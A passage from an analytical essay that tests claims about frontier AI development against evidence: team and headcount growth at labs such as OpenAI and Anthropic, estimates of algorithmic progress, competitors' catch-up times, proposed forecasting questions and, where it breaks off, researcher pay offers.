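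Guo and colleagues propose a replacement, the Scale-Balanced Citation Index. It gives each paper a credit of

w = c / f(a)

where c is the number of citations, a is the number of authors, and f(a) is either a itself or its square root. The index then adds up the credits from papers with at least 26 authors (W_L) and from smaller papers (W_S), and combines the totals:

M = α × g(W_L) + (1 − α) × g(W_S)

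The weight α sets how much large papers count, and g can leave the totals alone or compress them, for example with a logarithm.

The choice of f can reverse the ranking of two researchers. If α is one half, g leaves the totals unchanged and f divides by the number of authors, a researcher whose only paper is the Gemini report scores 1.7, and one whose only paper has four authors and 40 citations scores 5. If f instead divides by the square root of the number of authors, they score 62.5 and 10. Guo and colleagues chose the settings by testing many combinations on invented publication records, so they have not shown that the index picks out the right people in practice. The index also gives all of a paper's authors the same credit, so it can't show how many of the Gemini report's 1,361 authors were essential.

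Some of the growth in author lists reflects a slow change in custom across the whole field. Poleg's *Authors per AI Research Paper* charts the average and median number of authors on AI articles since 1990, using the research catalogue OpenAlex, and shows that teams have become larger. Poleg cautions that the counts do not measure how much each author contributed. A slow change in custom cannot explain Meta's increase from 14 names to 559 in 17 months.

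### Headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic

Staff counts measure team size without requiring a decision about who deserves credit. The Information reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. Anthropic's October filing gave its headcount as about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The version amended in November gave the increase over the past year as about 170%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025.

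| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | | about 940 |
| September 2025 | | about 1,960 |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | |
| September 2026 | | about 5,300 |

Anthropic has therefore grown about threefold a year since the start of 2023, and OpenAI a little over twofold a year up to March 2026.

In the latest report on OpenAI's headcount, the *Financial Times* cited two people with knowledge of the matter who said the company planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, mostly by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*). Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) linked the plan to a push to sell to businesses, where OpenAI had been losing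 customers to Anthropic.

OpenAI's plan to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 staff in just over nine months is equivalent to growing 2.1-fold a year, about its average since early 2023. It is unclear whether OpenAI will reach 8,000, because both figures come from the same press report and its filing for a share sale is still confidential.

### Revenue per employee as a check

Revenue per employee can help check a headcount when total revenue is known. Anthropic reported trailing 12-month revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee in September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Multiplying $6.6 million by a headcount of 5,300 gives revenue of $35 billion. Revenue had grown about 13-fold, from about $2.7 billion, and dividing that earlier figure by $1.4 million gives about 1,920 employees. The growth in headcount implies a similar number, 1,960, so the disclosures are at least consistent.

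The same method cannot show whether OpenAI still has 4,500 employees or already has 8,000. OpenAI told investors that its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At an annual rate, that is $8.9 million per employee with 4,500 staff and $5 million with 8,000. Neither figure looks impossible, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion works out at $12.8 million per employee on the same basis.

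Published ratios can also rely on estimated headcounts. When Epoch AI calculates revenue per employee, it often has newer figures for revenue than for headcount, so it assumes that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. Readers therefore can't use those ratios to check whether hiring has slowed.

These ratios also show that a company's commercial size depends little on its headcount. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 86-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while its headcount rose a little more than fivefold, according to the filing as reported in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). Meta earns $3.2 million per employee and Google $2.5 million, according to calculations in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026).

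Compute has also grown faster than staff. Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 4.8 times those of a year earlier, but its headcount was 2.7 times as large. Compute costs per employee rose from about $1.0 million a quarter to $1.9 million, partly because of Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts.

### Why the counts disagree

Market-research firms publish headcount estimates that are often much higher than those in the press. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) reproduces a series of estimates from one such firm, Revelio Labs.

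| Anthropic's headcount | Revelio Labs | Press or company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 701 | 300 | 2.3 |
| End of 2024 | 1,314 | about 940 | 1.4 |
| September 2025 | 2,403 | about 1,960 | 1.2 |

These firms don't fully explain their methods, but they can draw on LinkedIn profiles, surveys and news reports. A profile may still list the company after its owner leaves, and contractors or interns may name the company as their employer, so the estimates could be too high. Epoch AI, which collects staff counts from company statements and established media, tries to count full-time, permanent employees and exclude part-time data contractors.

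Press counts, by contrast, are often too low because they are out of date when published. If a company grows 2.7-fold a year, a six-month-old figure is 39% too low, so an accurate current estimate would look too high by a factor of 1.6 in comparison.

The errors affect growth rates as well as levels. Between late 2023 and September 2025, Revelio's series grew 3.4-fold, while the press and company figures grew 6.5-fold. Sci-Tech Today also misstates Anthropic's growth in the year to early 2026 as 13.4%, although the counts in the same table, 1,573 and 3,830, imply 143%. The company's own filing is the best source where it exists.

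Comparisons between companies are harder still. Epoch AI's figure for Google DeepMind covers only that division, so it leaves out many people at Google who do the kind of support work that OpenAI has to staff itself. Companies also differ in whether they hire people or pay contractors. In March 2026, xAI was advertising 27 jobs producing human data for its models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no dedicated openings for human labellers. Filling those jobs would raise xAI's headcount, but a competitor could buy the same labour from a supplier without raising its own.

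### Who the new employees are

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the open roles on the companies' hiring pages by function. Sales and related jobs had become the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Share of open roles, March 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related jobs | 31% (17% a year earlier) | 28% (18% a year earlier) |
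| Of which, helping customers adopt AI | 11% (5% a year earlier) | 17% (11% a year earlier) |
| Research | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its open roles, so it must have had about 700 openings. About 50 of them would be in research and about 200 in sales.

Many of the jobs in the adoption row are technical. An engineer who installs Claude at a bank may write code all day without working on the model itself. Anthropic was already planning more adoption work in September 2025, when it said it would expand its applied AI team fivefold and triple its staff outside the United States that year, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

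Denain and Hutcheson point out that job postings are weak evidence about existing staff. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or to none, and a team with 20 openings could be large or brand new. The "research" category also leaves out the engineers who keep thousands of chips working during a training run, although building a frontier model requires them just as much.

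Anthropic's internal records show a much smaller shift than its job postings do. Technical employees fell from 61% of its staff to 56% in a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026), which describes a report from the company's research institute. Applying those shares to its headcounts gives about 1,200 technical employees in September 2025 and 3,000 in September 2026. The shares and headcounts may not be from exactly the same dates, but technical staff seem to have grown about 2.5-fold while everyone else grew threefold.

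Anthropic's new technical staff are also more experienced. The junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026). In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Technical teams still kept growing, so AI had at most slowed their growth by then.

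### The small teams

Companies hire when they have money, whether or not they need the people. Synthesia, which makes AI video software, grew from 139 employees to 300 in 2023 after raising only $156 million in total, and Cohere, which develops language models, grew from 150 to 275. Rising headcount is therefore poor evidence that a small team could not compete. The few small teams that have tried to build leading models are better evidence.

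DeepSeek has the best record of getting strong results with fewer people and less compute. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for less than two months and took less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek then built R1 on top of V3. R1 scored 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and had 194 people on its author list, while Llama 3.1 405B, released six months earlier, scored 129.0 and had 559. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that training a model to reason worked, so DeepSeek knew the approach was worth pursuing. Even so, R1 appeared only about a month after o1 reached a similar score.

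That is a success for a modest team, but DeepSeek still needed well over a hundred people, and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent years stockpiling chips. DeepSeek later fell back, to a lag of 7.5 months by December 2025.

Thinking Machines is closer to Habryka's picture of a few exceptional people leaving to start again. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers, many from OpenAI. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and kept hiring, so the team behind its first large model, Inkling, was probably bigger than 30. Inkling scored 148.7 in July 2026, a level GPT-5 had passed 11 months earlier. The best closed models at the time were almost 14 points ahead of Inkling. The company has not disclosed how much compute it used for Inkling.

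Safe Superintelligence stayed smaller, with about 20 employees in the spring of 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had raised $3 billion. He argued that it was closer to its rivals in research compute than the totals suggest, because large laboratories spend so much on serving customers and building products. This is partly right, since OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for research. But that half cost about $8 billion, more than twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. The company had not released a model when he spoke, so outsiders could not measure how far it was from the frontier.

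Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that he had become more convinced that small teams of very talented people were best for frontier research. Meta put a few dozen researchers into a core group called TBD Lab, and spared it in October 2025 when the company cut about 600 jobs from the rest of its AI division. By the end of that year, Meta's AI laboratory had the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, and its core researchers could rely on many other people to run them. A small team of this kind is consistent with the economic models, but Meta's example doesn't support the idea that ten outsiders could catch up.

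### Did teams keep growing?

Based on headcount, Christiano's claim is true beyond reasonable doubt, and five more months can't change that. Anthropic has more than 60 times as many employees as it did at the start of 2023, and OpenAI had 12 times as many in March 2026 as in February 2023.

Contributor lists also grew at Google, Meta and Alibaba. Even considerable inconsistency in who gets credit would not explain all of this growth, but the series above stops in July 2025 and DeepSeek's list hardly grew.

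The size of the core research team is the hardest to judge and the most relevant to the dispute with Habryka. Anthropic's technical staff more than doubled in a year, so the group building its models probably grew too, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. Meta deliberately kept its own group small. The claim is probably true of core teams too, with slower growth than the headcounts suggest. Thinking Machines started with about 30 people, and 17 months later it was no more than a year behind the frontier. It had hired more people by then, but the number needed to get that close may still have grown much less than the number the leading companies employ.

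### Five more years of hiring

Even moderate annual growth produces a large increase over five years. A company whose staff grows 1.7-fold a year, slightly less than the increase OpenAI planned for 2026, has 2.9 times its original staff after two years, 4.9 times after three, 8.4 times after four and 14.2 times after five. At that rate, Anthropic would have about 75,000 employees in September 2031. If it kept growing 2.7-fold a year, it would have about 760,000, more than three times as many as Microsoft had in 2025.

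A forecast should therefore allow for a marked slowdown: *Will Anthropic's annual report for 2030 give a headcount of at least 26,500?*

That is five times the figure for September 2026, and reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 46% a year. Growth of 1.7-fold a year would bring the total to about 50,000 employees. If Anthropic has listed its shares, it should publish the report in early 2031, well before the forecast is decided in December. The count should include employees who join through acquisitions but exclude contractors. If Anthropic no longer files accounts, the forecaster can use the latest figure that Epoch AI rates as "Confident".

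Another question addresses what Christiano and Habryka actually disagreed about: *On 1 December 2031, will any of the ten highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index come from a developer with fewer than 100 employees?*

The limit of 100 favours Habryka, who had about ten people in mind. The headcount should be the last figure that the company or an established news organisation gave before the model's release. It should include any parent company, so that a small group inside Meta doesn't qualify. The developer must also have trained the model from scratch. Otherwise a handful of people could download a strong open-weight model, improve it slightly, and enter the top ten mainly because of a much larger team's work.

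## Whether clever ideas bring less than they did, from experiments and statistical estimates

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out two and a half years later and took about a fifth as much, yet it scored 145.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with GPT-4's 126.2. In between, developers found better ways to design models, choose training text and teach models to reason. Christiano expected the improvements from such ideas to keep shrinking. One large reduction in compute doesn't refute him, because earlier reductions might have been larger, and because it isn't clear what he expected to shrink.

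### Four things that could shrink

Clever ideas could bring less than they did in four senses. They might account for a smaller share of progress, with compute accounting for more. A typical idea might save less compute than it used to. Each researcher might contribute less. Or an idea might give its inventor a shorter lead, because competitors copy it sooner.

These can move in different directions, as an invented laboratory shows.

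| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | fourfold | twofold |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | threefold | threefold |
| Useful ideas found | 10 | 10 |
| Researchers | 100 | 200 |
| Time until a competitor copies an idea | 12 months | 4 months |

The typical idea brings the same gain in both years, about 12%, since ten gains of that size multiply to roughly threefold. The share of progress due to ideas, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply, rises from 44% to 61%, but only because compute grew more slowly. Each researcher contributes half as much in the second year, and an idea's lead lasts a third as long. Whether clever ideas bring less therefore depends on which measure in the table is used.

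The gain per researcher is the easiest of the four to predict. If efficiency improves at a constant rate while research staff double every year, the gain per researcher halves every year, falling to an eighth after three years.

### Measuring ideas by the compute they save

Researchers can't count ideas reliably, so they estimate how much compute better methods save. These estimates usually compare models that differ in size, date and much else, because developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods.

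The most widely used estimate is a threefold saving every year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who used models from 2012 to 2023. They started with a formula for how well a model predicts text:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, E is the lower limit on the loss, and the other letters are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if a 2020 model had more parameters and more training text than a 2015 model with the same N and D. They used the growth rates that best fit the data to calculate how much compute better methods saved.

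Loss is a poor guide to what users can do with a model, and benchmarks quickly become too easy to be useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

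They estimated k from Meta's Llama models, because the members of each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Whatever compute doesn't explain goes into b, which rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

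That result depends heavily on which Llama family one uses. The first two generations give savings of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, because extra compute seems to have helped its larger versions less. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no progress to a fiftyfold saving every year.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some model has reached it. For each of a range of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines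 he trusted showed a 57-fold fall, which he rounded to 60.

The individual lines fell by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two wasteful models were responsible for the result. Scher removed both and still got falls of 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic accepted that correction but still did not accept the method, yet forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year, close to Scher's median.

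| Estimate | Models | Compute saved each year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, pre-training | threefold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pre-training | sixfold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 |

### Why the estimates differ

The MIRI estimate includes the advantages of following, which make catching up easier than going first. For example, a developer can distil a small model from a larger one, and the larger model's training compute does not count towards the small one's total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Scher's data also include post-training and recent reasoning models, whereas the threefold estimate covers only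 pre-training. Reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for every answer, which offsets some of the saving.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance target chosen. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because old methods could reach it with a little more compute. A harder target would have made nearly all the progress look algorithmic, since old methods might never have reached it. Hernandez and Brown warned that their measure misses the ideas that first make a capability possible.

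Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay and led both studies described above, acknowledges weaknesses in this work. His 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might therefore be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's best guess is now a tenfold saving each year, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2 and 50, but he says his estimate could easily change.

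Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures of roughly three- to fourfold a year and argues that they measure different things. The three rows of the table also come from different methods, so they are not evidence that progress sped up from threefold to sixfold to 16-fold. None of the studies repeats one method on earlier and later periods precisely enough to show whether ideas now save less compute than they did.

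### Removing one idea at a time

An ablation experiment measures an idea's effect more directly. Researchers remove the idea from a modern training recipe, retrain the model, and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much compute several changes saved in training small language models. They changed the activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies), the method for tracking word order, the normalisation that keeps internal numbers in a workable range, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, and the schedule for the size of those adjustments. None of these changes saved as much as half the compute.

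The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together with the saving from the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, they would have given a 21.7-fold improvement over the older LSTM design, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for better data and two other ideas that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test brings the total to about 76-fold, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

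Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by varying the size of the models. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at everything it has read. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The advantage grew because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. If the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is compute, the saving is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). The saving stays constant when a and b are equal, which was roughly true in the experiments for the smaller changes made since 2017. When b is larger than a, the same idea saves more as compute increases.

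Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and got a total compute saving of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training text account for 88% of that saving.

Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to more than 100,000 times the compute of any of them. An earlier version of the study estimated a saving of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, and the higher compute probably explains only part of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few people have tried to train large ones.

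*Algorithmic progress in language models* had concluded instead that changes in these exponents were negligible. But it relied on historical data, in which newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to tell a method that works better at scale from one that is simply newer. The experiments are stronger evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in frontier models.

### When ideas and compute can't be separated

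If an idea saves more compute at larger scale, the share of progress due to ideas has no single value, because it depends on whether the idea or the extra compute is counted first. Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed tenfold for a small model and a hundredfold for one trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Together, the design and the extra compute are equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in compute. A developer who adopts the design first would credit it with tenfold, or 20% of the total in logarithms, while one who adds the compute first would credit it with a hundredfold, or 40%, even though both end up with the same model.

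A developer can measure rapid progress without discovering anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models, all with the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Part of the threefold yearly saving may therefore come from the Transformer, an idea from 2017 whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips to train larger models.

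Compute also helps people find ideas. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most clever methods would never have been discovered if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by trial and error. The ablation results make this more plausible, because an idea that helps mainly in large models can look unremarkable in a small-scale test, and a team that can run only small tests may discard it.

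This is a difficulty for Habryka's small team, which would need large experiments to recognise some of the best ideas and large training runs to benefit from them.

### Better data or better ideas

Much of the algorithmic progress in these estimates may come from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen 3, which was also trained on vast quantities of artificial maths problems, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen 3 does much better on benchmarks partly because its developers chose text that resembles them. Llama 2 can probably reproduce more information from obscure sources, such as old forum posts, which benchmarks don't test.

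In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han experimented with combinations of model designs and datasets. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. On what they call a naive interpretation of the result, better data accounted for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

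Whether gains from data count as cleverness depends on how a company got the data. Writing a program that recognises useful web pages takes an idea, while paying thousands of people to write examples mostly takes money. Surge AI, which sells such work, had revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Ho's essay. The estimates don't distinguish between the two, so they probably overstate what ideas alone contributed.

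### The search for a secret sauce

If a few companies had much better ideas than everyone else, their models should score higher than their compute predicts. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, with four components:

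log-odds of a correct answer = compute + release period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score after a correction for guessing. Ten times as much compute raises them by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. The effect of each other component can be expressed as the increase in compute that would have had the same effect. Between the first period, centred on spring 2023, and the last, centred on autumn 2024, improvements in methods shared by the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. That is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the older threefold estimate.

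Developers differed much more than that. Microsoft got as much from its compute as small developers would have got from 60 times the amount, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Even among models from the same developer, one near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom, so a company's secret methods evidently don't make all its models equally efficient.

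Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. They compared the best model in their data for the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best for the last period, GPT-4.5.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%, early to late |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared by the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
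| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Below the frontier, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among the main developers, and shared and private methods contributed about equally to the fall. Private methods here include learning from a larger model, so some of the saving again comes from compute that another model used.

The frontier comparison has two serious weaknesses. It doesn't start at the frontier, because GPT-4 was already available in the first period and scored almost 13 points higher than Llama 2 70B on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper also relies on outside guesses for closed models' training compute, and puts GPT-4.5's at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 200 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, whereas tmychow put the increase in pre-training compute at tenfold.

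With the tenfold increase, compute would have grown about 250-fold between the two models in the table instead of 5,000-fold. Using the paper's coefficients, it would explain +1.9 of the +2.5, or about three-quarters of the improvement, instead of more than all of it. Compute would still be the largest factor, and Mertens and colleagues found that it also remained the largest when they removed the models with guessed figures. The claim that ideas hardly mattered at the frontier is much less secure.

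The study also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. Adding these models made the frontier look less dependent on scale. The study therefore ends just as reasoning, the most important idea of the period, was starting to affect the results.

### Reasoning models as a test

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. We would not expect this speedup if ideas brought less than they used to.

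A single idea that saved a fixed amount of compute would have raised scores once, without changing how fast they rose afterwards. In September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was about 5 points above the line for other models. By June 2026, the gap would have been about 18 points if the older trend had continued. Either further ideas or more compute spent on the same idea must have added to the original gain.

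More compute was certainly part of it, because developers have rapidly increased these models' reinforcement learning. The idea may also have required starting with a large model. Ho thinks such training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it earlier.

This reply weakens the case that ideas alone caused the acceleration, but it doesn't support the claim that ideas now bring less. Developers could already have used more compute for ordinary pre-training, and OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5, which scored 5 points below the earlier o1. Reasoning was a better use of the money. Even its initial tenfold saving in pre-training was larger than that from any of the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues removed.

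Reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration. When Ho and colleagues searched their data for a change in the trend, they found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from spring 2024, several months before o1 was released. Their method isn't very reliable, though, since it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

Competitors also caught up quickly. The table shows how long five record-setting models stayed ahead of every other company's models on the index.

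| Model | Score | First competitor to match it | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 11.6 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 1.5 |

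A new way of training models gave OpenAI a lead of about four months. GPT-4's earlier lead lasted almost a year, although it depended heavily on compute as well as ideas. Both lengths are uncertain because the scores used to estimate them are uncertain, but the error would have to be large for the four-month lead to have really been twelve months.

### Did cleverness bring less?

The gain per researcher has almost certainly shrunk. Staff at the leading laboratories at least doubled every year from 2023 to 2025, growing at least eightfold in total. To keep the gain per person constant, a threefold yearly saving would have had to rise to at least 3^8, or about 6,600-fold. Even if the yearly saving had risen from threefold to MIRI's highest estimate of 60-fold, progress measured in logarithms would have been only 3.7 times as fast, and the gain per person would have fallen by more than half.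 Many of the new employees don't do research, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

The lead a developer gets from a new idea has probably shrunk too, from close to a year to a few months. The evidence is thin, because only o1's lead can be traced mainly to one new idea. Mertens and colleagues also found large and lasting differences in efficiency between developers, so some know-how evidently spreads slowly.

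Nobody has shown that the typical idea saves less than it used to. Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested brought small gains, while a few ideas in each decade have brought very large ones. But across computer science, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found that researchers improved 34% of known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, perhaps because they had already found the easy improvements or because some algorithms could not be improved further. No comparable count exists for AI, and reasoning models are one large recent exception to any decline.

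Christiano's claim about the share of progress due to ideas looks more wrong than right since 2024. Epoch AI once attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to scale. Ho and colleagues' central estimates are that capability grows by 0.55 units a year and that better methods would add 0.3 units a year with no extra training compute, which leaves less than half for scale. Their range for better methods, 0.1 to 0.5, is too wide to prove a change. But progress on the index more than doubled in speed, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, which would be odd if ideas were contributing less and less. Counting the compute that companies used to find those ideas would make the answer uncertain again.

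The short leads and the ideas that bring gains only at scale both support Christiano's argument about small teams, and they matter more to it than the overall share does.

### A forecast with compute held constant

A test of cleverness in 2031 should stop developers from raising the score by buying more chips: *On 1 December 2031, will any model trained with no more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP score at least 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index?*

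The limit is roughly what GPT-4 used. Between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the score achievable within that limit rose by at least 7.4 points a year. At the same pace it would reach about 191 by December 2031, and at half the pace about 168, so 180 is roughly midway between steady progress and a clear slowdown.

Whether a model qualifies should depend on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, provided Epoch AI rates that estimate at least "Likely". The estimate should include reinforcement learning. Models that learned from larger models should count, because developers often don't disclose this, although a "yes" result would then partly reflect compute spent on the larger models. The question should fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 in case the scale changes.

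There should be a separate question about how long a lead lasts: *Will any model released between January 2027 and May 2031 stay ahead of every other company's models on the index for at least six months?* None of the four leads in the table since 2024 lasted that long. A yes would not prove that an idea was responsible, since a company could also gain a six-month lead by outspending everyone else, but a no would mean that neither ideas nor money had produced one.

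## How much individual researchers matter, from pay, departures, citations and voting control

A new idea now gives a developer a shorter lead than it did in 2023, yet developers are paying record sums for people who might have the next one. Both trends are consistent with Christiano's fourth claim, in which he expected individual researchers to gain influence in absolute terms but lose it in relative terms. Checking the claim requires measuring absolute and relative influence separately.

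### What counts as influence

| Kind of influence | Absolute measure | Relative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute a person directs | Dollars or FLOP a year | Share of the developer's research compute |
| Ideas that others adopt | Compute saved in all the models that use them | Share of the total saving |
| Decisions on training runs | Cost of the runs a person can approve or stop | One divided by the number of people who decide |
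| Formal control | Spending of the company in which a person votes | Share of the votes, or of the deciding votes |

One person can rank high on one measure of influence and low on another. For example, the inventor of a popular method may direct very little compute, and a founder with a decisive vote may not have run an experiment in years.

Decisions on training runs are the most likely exception to the part of Christiano's claim about relative influence. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories and argues that the core teams stay small as companies grow. A company can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but it trains only a few large models a year, and adding people to the group that makes the final choices about design and data seems impossible. If five people make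 those choices and the cost of a run rises from $10 million to $1 billion, each person still has a fifth of the say, but over a hundred times as much spending.

People outside the labs cannot observe most of this. Pay is easier to observe, and it roughly reflects how much an employer values a person's expected absolute influence.

### The offers of 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering many of his staff signing bonuses of about $100 million and even more in yearly pay (Fortune, 2025). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025). Lucas Beyer, who had just moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, wrote that none of the three had received such a bonus (post reproduced by Asianet Newsable).

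The quarrel was partly about the word "bonus". Bosworth reportedly told staff that some new hires had been offered $100 million as total compensation.

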